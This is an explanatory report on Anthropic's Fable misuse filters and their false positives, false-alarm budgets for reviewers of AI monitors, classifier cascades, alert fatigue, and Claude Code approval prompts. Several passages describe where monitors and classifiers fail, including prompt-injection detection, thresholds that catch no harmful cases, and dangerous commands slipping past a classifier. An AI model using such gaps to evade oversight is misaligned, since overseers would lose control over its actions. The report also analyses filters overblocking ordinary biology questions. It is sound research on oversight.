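The August rewrite of the biology filter cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly helping people with everyday questions. Anthropic said that users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and that doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

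The 85% reduction is another average, and some groups of users may have seen no change. If 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks had come from health and school questions and 15 from professional research, allowing all the health and school questions would have cut fallbacks by 85% without helping researchers. Anthropic didn't break the figure down by profession, but its description of what the filter still blocked suggests that researchers gained much less than other users.

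Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and a revised cyber filter. Anthropic reports that the new safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

Part of the improvement came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks this for compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. The distinction is useful because the filter can detect the type of file but not whether the user is honest. It is imperfect because attackers can read open-source code, and the filter still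 blocks honest researchers who examine products whose source code is secret.

To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and a language model picked out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did. The new filter also got the maximum score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful examples. This suggests that the detector itself improved, because only raising the threshold would have let more harmful requests through. But because the sample came from users of older models, it may have left out the harder defensive jobs that people would bring to a stronger model, which are probably the ones that look most like attacks.

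On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 under the same arrangement. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations that need more than Fable offers can apply for Mythos through the verification programmes. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card, that the two are still a single model, and that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

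### What the blocked professions lost

Anthropic concedes much of the charge that the filters made Fable useless to whole professions. In August it wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". In the Fable 5.1 system card, it concludes that the model gives no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the filter consistently intervened during its cyber tests. A virologist or penetration tester who already had Opus 4.8 therefore gained almost nothing for their core work.

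Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to delay the release, and that blocked users still had a capable older model. The filters also provided some protection. In a test by one of Anthropic's partners, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts part of Anthropic's defence, calling the biology and cybersecurity filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating but saying that Anthropic was within its power to use them and was being consistent.

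How much users lost depends on the difference between the two models, which varies with the task. On GPQA Diamond it must have been small, since Opus 4.8 answered at least 85% of the blocked questions correctly (the 37.6% it got right divided by the maximum of 44.4% that the filter could have blocked). On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The difference was larger still in biology research. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time.

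A later exercise measured the difference in estimated working time. Expert teams used a model to plan difficult scientific projects, some involving viruses that infect bacteria. According to the Fable 5.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Both are rough judgements, and no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Still, they suggest that losing "only the difference between two models" can mean losing almost half the benefit.

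The gap in ability between Fable and Opus also determines how much a filter protects. If Opus can answer a question just as well, diverting it from Fable has little effect on either an honest user or an attacker. When Fable is much better at the task, the filter withholds something valuable from both. Anthropic therefore can't argue that, for the same requests, biologists lost little but the filter withheld a great deal from people who wanted to build weapons.

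This makes the blocks on school biology the hardest to defend. An answer to the giraffe question would give an attacker nothing that Opus or a textbook wouldn't. Anthropic's best reply is that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so a filter that lets through everything that looks ordinary will miss some of them. That justifies blocking some harmless questions about virology or toxicology, but it is a weak reason to block questions about natural selection. Anthropic later decided to allow educational questions, which suggests that it did not think those blocks were worth keeping.

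The blocks on professional research did more damage but are easier to defend. In this area the model's extra ability is large, and so is the possible harm. If Anthropic had waited until August to launch with the better filter, professional biologists would still have had no access to Fable for their research. Everyone else would have waited about two months for the model, and people with ordinary health questions would have avoided a frustrating summer. The researchers have a stronger complaint about verified access. At launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join a programme "in the coming weeks", but in August it was still setting one up.

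Comparing the launch with no release also leaves out the options in between. Anthropic could have made fallback the default for the API, so that a false alarm never ended in a refusal. It could also have allowed a short list of plainly educational subjects at launch. Each would have taken some engineering time and might have given attackers another opening, but neither would have required waiting for a finished filter.

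### The pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, an option it had rejected in June. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Existing models are not affected. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

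*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the announcement as part of a larger argument that companies should slow down enough to develop AI safely, without stopping. Amodei writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers use and how they test them.

The pause makes Anthropic's earlier defence more believable, because it shows that the company is willing to hold a model back. It also weakens the suggestion that a broad filter was the only practical choice, since Anthropic was evidently able to wait. A broad filter lets most people use the new model and mainly restricts a few professions, whereas a pause withholds the model from everyone, including, if Anthropic makes no exception for them, the biologists and security researchers who might have received it through a verification programme.

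Biologists could get a more useful model out of the pause if Anthropic makes the filters' detector more accurate. But if the company mainly widens the safety margin, the next Fable could frustrate them as much as the first one did.

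## How many false alarms reviewers can absorb

Anthropic's filters divert or refuse requests without anyone reading them first, so they can act on any number a day. But a person has to check each alarm a monitor raises. The number of false alarms reviewers can handle in a given time, called the false-alarm budget, therefore limits how sensitive the monitor can be.

### From staff numbers to a false-positive rate

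Suppose ten reviewers can each handle 60 alarms in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. Together they have a capacity *K* of 600 alarms. If the monitor raises *T* = 20 correct alarms a day, there is room for 580 false ones. With *H* = 2 million harmless actions a day, the false-positive rate *f* has to satisfy

*f* ≤ (*K* − *T*) / *H* = 580 / 2,000,000 = 0.029%.

Only 3.3% of the alarms would be correct, but the team could still investigate every one. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the rate of the classifier that checks Anthropic's coding agent, would raise 8,000 false alarms a day on the same traffic, and the company would need 134 reviewers.

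The permitted rate falls as traffic grows, even if nobody changes the monitor. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review, *L* is the time a proper review takes and *C* is the reviewers' available time. Hiring and training raise *C* slowly, while AI can raise *V* quickly. A manager can double the team's capacity on paper by cutting *L* from eight minutes to four, but the paper warns that rushed reviews become more lenient and less reliable.

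The false alarm rate also has to be measured per item that a reviewer opens. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that developers usually test monitors on single steps, while companies pay for reviews of whole tasks. The rate per task can be much higher than the rate per step, because every step in a long task is another chance for a false alarm.

### Why waits lengthen before the team is full

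If a team can clear 600 alarms a day but receives 660, it falls behind by 60 a day. After 20 working days, the backlog is 1,200 alarms, or two days' work for the whole team. It keeps growing as long as alarms arrive faster than the team can clear them.

Waits lengthen well before that point because alarms arrive irregularly. Reviewers who are idle in a quiet half hour can't save that time for a busy one. The table uses the standard formula for ten people sharing one queue, which assumes that alarms arrive at random and that review times vary widely around an average, here eight minutes.

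| Alarms a day | Share of capacity | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 540 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 570 | 95% | 13 minutes |
| 594 | 99% | 77 minutes |
| 600 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

Going from 570 to 594 alarms a day makes the average wait almost six times as long. A 77-minute wait may be acceptable for a suspicious account, but it is too long if an agent is deleting a database.

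In practice, alarms also come in bursts, as Waymo's confirmation requests did during the power cut. Suppose a faulty software update sets off 200 extra alarms in one morning. A team working at 80% of capacity can take 120 extra alarms a day, so it catches up in under two days. At 95%, it can take only 30 and needs nearly a week. A sensible plan therefore leaves some capacity unused. If the ten reviewers plan for 540 alarms a day, the permitted false-positive rate drops only slightly, from 0.029% to 0.026%, and waits are much shorter.

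### How many alarms security teams receive

Many large companies have a security operations centre, a team that investigates alerts from the software protecting their computers and networks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on helping these teams. It cites a measurement at one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, ten reviewers handling 600 alerts a day between them would see one such alert about every 17 working days. The survey also cites industry reports of high daily alert volumes and growing backlogs.

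The most detailed figures for 2026 come from a security vendor's review of about 16.9 million customer alerts, presented in The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026). AI tools and agents triggered about 73,000 of the alerts (0.43%), and the number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June. The vendor classified 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% (about 15) as real attacks.

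Most of the false alarms came from ordinary work. Coding agents read stored passwords, open network tunnels and download software, and detection software can't tell this activity from the early stages of a break-in. Companies that adopt agents therefore increase the share of borderline cases their own security teams have to review.

The vendor did the sorting itself, and it has a commercial interest in alert overload. Its precision figure is about 6% if correct alarms include genuine risks, such as an agent running with its permission checks switched off, but 0.02% if they include only attacks.

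### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to keep false alarms within the number reviewers can handle is to raise the monitor's threshold, but the monitor then misses more harm. For some monitors, no threshold keeps false alarms within the limit. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assumed that a company could tolerate flagging up to 10% of harmless agent runs, and looked for the monitors that caught the most misuse within that limit.

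One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind it. It caught 95.6% of attacks in which a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. It failed on prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Even at its highest threshold, it flagged 63% of the harmless runs, because it reacted to the malicious instruction in the text even though the agent had refused to follow it. A version that rated only the agent's actions caught 99.7% of the injection attacks within the budget.

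A good overall score can hide this problem. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that read an AI model's internal activity tried to predict whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction. It ranked a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one 92% of the time. But at the threshold that limited the false-alarm rate to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt. The ranking score averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle.

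### Ranking, sampling and grouping

A team can also leave the threshold alone and review the highest-scoring alarms first. If 1,200 arrive and the team reviews 600, the other half go unread. Ndichu and colleagues use the term "uninvestigated rate" for the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. This rate is worth reporting beside the false-positive rate because a team that has stopped opening half its alarms can still appear to be coping. Ranking also depends on a score that separates real alarms from false ones, and a monitor's own score may not do that.

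If the team instead reviews a random half, it will on average find only half of the real cases, but it can estimate the precision of the whole pile, which it can't do from the top of a ranked list. Sampling traffic that raised no alarm is also useful because it can reveal misses. In the notation of *Flow-by-Flow*, if a share *p* of *V* outputs contain errors and reviewers detect a share *d* of those, the institution sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). The number of missed errors grows with volume, even if the review team's record looks as good as ever.

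Auditing too few automated decisions can increase reviewers' workload. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a fraud team that could automate decisions only after audits had provided enough evidence that this was safe. On one dataset, with the true outcomes arriving three periods late, auditing 5% of automated decisions left people reviewing 27.0% of all cases. Auditing 10% reduced that share to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. On two other datasets, people had to review nearly every case when audit rates were low.

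Grouping combines alarms that seem to have the same cause, as Axelsson did when he treated ten log records as one event. If 1,200 alarms form 300 groups, the team can handle them all in half a day, provided a group takes no longer to review than a single alarm. But a reviewer might open three alarms in a group of 40, find them harmless and close the rest, including one from a real attack. Researchers have proposed many ways to group alarms, but Ndichu and colleagues found that most of the leading methods had been tested on public datasets or in simulations rather than in working security centres.

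### Cascades

Anthropic's two-stage filters are cascades, in which a cheap check decides what a better, more expensive one sees. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless traffic, and the second blocks 4% of the harmless traffic it receives. The cascade then blocks

5% × 4% = 0.2%

of harmless traffic. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful inputs and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch

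98% × 95% ≈ 93%.

If the second check takes 100 times as much work as the first, the cascade takes about 6 units of work per harmless input (1 + 5% × 100), compared with 100 for using the better check on everything. The cascade misses a few more harmful inputs, because anything that passes the first check skips the second.

A false alarm rate of 0.2% on 2 million harmless actions produces 4,000 false alarms, far more than ten reviewers can handle. For the reviewers to keep up, the second stage could flag at most 580 of the 100,000 harmless actions it received, or 0.58%. A cascade like this can be good enough for a filter, where nobody has to review the blocks, but raise too many false alarms for a monitor.

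### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's chatbot filters began as a prototype that was too strict to use and became a cascade that takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on artificial examples, which a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

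For the next version, which covered chemical weapons, the researchers first set limits on false positives, including at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a set of ordinary longer conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This is also a false-alarm budget, but it depends on users' patience rather than reviewers' time. As mentioned earlier, this version added 0.38 percentage points of refusals and 23.7% to computing costs. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 real conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals.

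The 2026 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares four systems, with the cost of the previous generation's safeguards set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a linear probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% |

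The first cascade sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage, but its first stage accounted for 77% of the computation because it processed all traffic. The final system replaced that first stage with the probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the chatbot has already made. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

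In its announcement, Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% and says the refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's. That compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the two figures come from different classifiers and different samples of traffic. The large, well-supported improvement is in computing, which Anthropic cut to an eighth in the last step while also making the system harder to jailbreak. In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third overall but rose slightly in that step.

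### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Setting a threshold by trial and error can use up the budget on the first day of real traffic. Schirmer and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses sequences known to be safe to set the threshold. The basic version keeps the false-alarm risk below the limit on average across the sets of safe sequences a designer might have collected. A stricter version keeps it below the limit for nearly all such sets. In the earlier example, the basic version allowed nine of 199 safe sequences to set off an alarm. A similar rule in Gao's paper, with 95% confidence, allows only four.

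Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the limits, and the monitors flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps on average, earlier than more complicated methods did. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and how many errors or how much harmful output the monitors caught depended on the safety score. With a classifier trained for the task, they caught nearly all the harmful output in one dataset. With a general-purpose safety classifier, they caught less than 80% in another. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, detection of wrong solutions fell from over 90% to about 50% when the researchers replaced an external checker of mathematical steps with the model's own confidence.

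A tight budget also requires a lot of data. If a designer sets the threshold at the highest risk score among *m* independent harmless cases, Gao shows that 95% confidence in a false-positive rate of at most α requires

*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

Setting a threshold that limits the false-positive rate to 5% requires 59 harmless cases. The 0.029% limit for the ten reviewers requires about 10,300, and if each takes as long to verify as an alarm, verifying them would take the whole team 17 days. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for the procedure to set a threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-positive rate of zero would look perfect on its own, but the monitor would have missed every harmful case.

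The guarantee can also fail by a wide margin when the traffic changes. In the prompt-injection test, Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but three monitors produced rates of 18.7% to 20%. The monitor with the 18.7% rate would have had about a 0.2% chance of a rate that high if the test cases had matched those used to set its threshold. A company that had hired enough reviewers for a 10% rate would have had almost twice as many false alarms as planned, so companies need to keep measuring the rate after launch.

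### Finding the false alarms in the pile

In October 2026, Yan and colleagues published a method that puts likely false alarms first. It learns from a few runs that people have confirmed to be safe (40 in each of the main tests) and from a set of unlabelled alarms.

The confirmed safe runs did not set off the monitor, so they differ from false alarms, which are safe runs that did. A model trained simply to separate the confirmed runs from the alarms would copy the monitor's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore shift the safe examples towards the boundary where the monitor starts to raise alarms. During training, they also avoid pushing an alarm down the list if it looks like it could be safe. They train several models, combine their rankings into one, and adjust the order using similarities between alarms.

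Of the 510 alarms in the main tests, 239 were false. The table shows how many false alarms reviewers would find if they opened only the top of the list. The figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Order of the list | False alarms among the first 27 | Among the first 104 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own score | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| Best earlier method of the same kind | 17.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 | 65.0 |

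Choosing 27 alarms at random would find about 12.7 false ones, so the monitor's own score did not help. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, the new method found 94 false alarms in the top 5%, while the earlier method found 66.

Deleting the top of the list unread would discard real alarms. In the main tests, the first 104 alarms included 39 real ones, about 14% of all the real alarms. In the larger test, more than half of the top 5% were real. Yan and colleagues rightly leave every alarm in force and change only the order. A team that wants to find attacks quickly may find the ranking more useful if it starts from the bottom, where real alarms should be more common.

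### Who should set the budget

When a company fixes the number of reviewers and then raises the alarm threshold until they can keep up, it also decides how much harm to miss. Suppose another reviewer would cost $400 a day and find one more real case every ten days. If the company doesn't hire them, it is treating the prevention of a case as worth less than $4,000. That may be reasonable for spam but indefensible for attacks on hospitals, and a manager who starts from the headcount can set the threshold without ever calculating this figure.

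The amount of review can instead depend on how much harm a miss would do. In a case study on environmental data, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found that the share of cases sent to a person rose from 1.7% to 44% as the assumed cost of a miss increased. When that cost was low, the reviews cost slightly more than the errors they prevented. When it was 20 times higher, review made the total cost 78% lower than under full automation.

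The same paper shows that adding reviewers can make results worse. The AI model was right on about 93% of the cases it passed to people. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time, but rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time. So reviewers help only if they judge the difficult cases better than the model does, at the speed the budget assumes.

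AI reviewers also face a trade-off between misses and false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI overseers with and without a detailed record of how another system had done its work. The record reduced misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the record would prevent seven misses and add 105 false alarms, so it would be worth having only if a miss did more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

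The people who pay for reviews are often not the ones harmed when misuse is missed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a misuse-detection system for business customers that want to keep their own data. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that customers investigate the alerts themselves in the November beta. This protects their privacy, and they know their own staff better than Anthropic does, but it also leaves them to review the false alarms. If Anthropic sets the alert threshold, it has less reason to avoid false alarms that others must review. If customers set it, they have good reason to look for stolen passwords, which threaten their own business, but less reason to pay reviewers to look for an employee who uses the model to attack someone else.

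When outsiders could be harmed, then, neither the company's finance department nor its customer should set the budget alone. Someone responsible for the harm should decide what share of it the company may miss, and managers should then work out how many reviewers that requires. If they can't hire enough, they can limit how many actions the agents take. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten reviewers can supervise fewer than 600,000 harmless actions a day, so a company with that many reviewers should not let its agents take 2 million a day if it wants every alarm checked.

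## What many alarms do to the people who receive them

Many people check the sixtieth alarm of the day less carefully than the first, although the calculations for review teams assumed equal care. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention and response to alarms after they have received many that needed no action. The term covers at least four different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

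### Four problems with one name

Overload occurs when alarms require more attention than a person has. A nurse who hears six alarms at once can't assess them all, however reliable they are. Habituation is a weakening reaction to a repeated signal, as when someone stops noticing a ticking clock, and it can affect a person with plenty of time. Justified distrust is a sensible response to a source that is usually wrong, since someone who has answered 50 false alarms has good reason to expect another. People also tend to overlook rare targets. Someone who searches a thousand bags for a single knife may well miss it, even if they have never had a false alarm.

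| Problem | What we should see if this is the cause | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Responses fall when more alarms arrive together and recover when the load drops | Fewer alarms per person, or more time for each |
| Habituation | People respond well to a new alarm, then less and less, although its accuracy hasn't changed | Remove repeats, change how the alarm looks or sounds |
| Justified distrust | Responses follow the share of alarms that are correct, and rest makes no difference | A better detector or a higher threshold |
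| Overlooking rare targets | Misses rise as real cases become rarer, even without false alarms | Planted test cases, a chance to correct hasty answers |

A new sound can counter habituation, but it won't restore trust in an alarm that is wrong 95% of the time. Nurses may hurry to the alarm for a week, until they discover that it is no more accurate than before. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* distinguished distrust from fatigue, saying that the hospital's record system gave no effective alerts, so the staff didn't rely on them and "there's no fatigue involved". A lighter workload would not make that clinician respond to more alerts.

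### Hospital monitors and drug warnings

Between 74% and 99% of alarms from patient monitors need no action, depending on the setting and the device. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026), a paper on monitoring patients at home, cites publications from 2012 and 2014 for this range. An alarm that needs no action may still be accurate. For example, a patient's heart rate may have crossed the limit for a few seconds and then returned to normal. But a nurse wants to know whether the patient is in danger, and by that measure the alarms have a precision of only 1% to 26%.

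Newer wearable monitors have similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found 48 studies on the effects of alerts. The effects were negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review which found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of these warnings. Many overrides are correct, because the doctor may know, for example, that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. The override rate alone can't measure alert fatigue, because a high rate could result from bad warnings as well as from careless doctors.

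### Separating overload from habituation

Ancker and colleagues tried to distinguish between two of these explanations. They used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York City, from 2010 to mid-2013. The records contained nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug warnings was below 1%. Because that rate had little room to fall, most of the evidence comes from the reminders.

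For every additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. If the effect multiplies, a clinician who gets two more reminders per visit than a colleague will accept about half as large a share (0.7² = 0.49). The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference. Acceptance therefore seems to depend on the number of reminders per visit, and a hospital that hired more doctors without changing its software might see no improvement.

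About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Ancker and colleagues count this as evidence of overload, because dismissing uninformative alerts takes effort. Justified distrust would explain the drop at least as well. A doctor who rejected a drug warning in March after considering it has little reason to accept it in June, and clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode 99.9% of its repeats.

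The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders to look for habituation. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for people over 65, and that decline probably came from patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. These clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

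The study compared clinicians who already differed in many ways, so it can't prove that extra alerts caused the lower acceptance. Sicker patients trigger more reminders and also leave the doctor less time to deal with them. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit actually accepted more reminders. Research on nurses has similar limits. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that UK nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10, but these findings relied partly on the nurses' own estimates at a single point in time.

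### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

People often respond to about the same share of alarms as turn out to be real, a habit psychologists call probability matching. As a result, they can miss more real cases with a sensitive detector than with a less sensitive one. Suppose a detector catches 95% of real cases, but only 10% of its alarms are real. If staff respond to 10% of the alarms and can't tell which are real, they will act on 9.5% of real cases. With a higher threshold, the detector might catch only 70% of real cases, but 60% of its alarms might be real. Staff who responded to 60% of those alarms would act on 42% of real cases.

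Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients to build alerts for unusual treatment decisions. A panel of experts reviewed 222 of the alerts and judged 25% to 66% of them correct, depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was. The share was highest for the most unusual decisions. If a hospital showed only those alerts, staff would trust them more, but the system would miss errors that looked more ordinary.

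False alarms and misses change people's behaviour in different ways. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes a flight simulator experiment in which people used a warning system that was right 60% of the time while doing other demanding tasks. When the system's errors were mostly false alarms, people were slow to turn to the problem after an alarm. When its errors were mostly misses, they looked away from a surveillance task, presumably to check for problems themselves. Distrust of an alarm can therefore harm unrelated work.

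Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an automatic aid must be before it helps. They combined 16 experiments in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid, and put the break-even point at 70% correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), repeated the analysis with a different selection of 12 studies and a better measure of how much each aid helped or hurt. It put the break-even point at 65%, with a wider interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two, the data would show no break-even point.

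The figure also includes the times a system was correctly silent, which makes it a poor guide when harm is rare. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The software scored above the break-even range when they counted a large set of correct silences and below it when they counted none.

Precision also didn't reliably predict whether an aid helped. In one experiment, people searching a display did better with an aid even though only 23% of its alarms were correct. In another, students with several flying tasks to handle did much worse with an aid whose alarms were correct 56% of the time. A false alarm does little harm when checking the screen is someone's only job, but it does more when they have to interrupt another task.

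### Why people miss what they rarely see

Even a person who trusts the system and has time may miss a real case because real cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Many of these misses are slips in responding. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. When only 2% of the displays contained a tool, people missed 31% of the tools if they couldn't change their answers, but only 10% if they could press a key to correct the previous one. They had evidently noticed the tool just after pressing the key for "nothing there". Giving reviewers a short time to reverse a decision might therefore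 catch some errors with little extra effort.

Forcing people to slow down works less well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists enforced delays among the remedies that have failed to remove the effect, along with showing searchers which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Planted targets worked better. Students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays, many or all of which contained a T, and told the students afterwards whether they had found it, they also found more of the real targets. False alarms stayed rare, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets had increased them.

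Planted targets helped mainly when they resembled the real ones, probably because they made that kind of target seem more common. A company that plants fake phishing emails among its security alerts may make its staff better at spotting phishing without helping them notice a stolen password. Airports already insert fake weapons into images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and check their performance.

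Boredom may be a large part of the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 people during a long search to ask whether their minds were on the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare. The finding relies on people's own reports, but if it is right, shorter shifts could help even when nobody is overloaded.

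Most targets in laboratory studies are far more common than real attacks. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. These prompts work like an alarm with a threshold so low that almost anything sets it off. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the prompts. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the approval rate was 97%.

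A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9%. The increase from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become less attentive or that the agent was making fewer bad requests. A test of attention has to include requests that a careful person would certainly refuse.

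Anthropic published such a test in August. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions instead of the user.

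The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As Willison points out, the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Adding a human check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused a smaller share of those commands than of the ones the classifier blocked, so whatever made a command hard for the classifier probably made it hard for people too.

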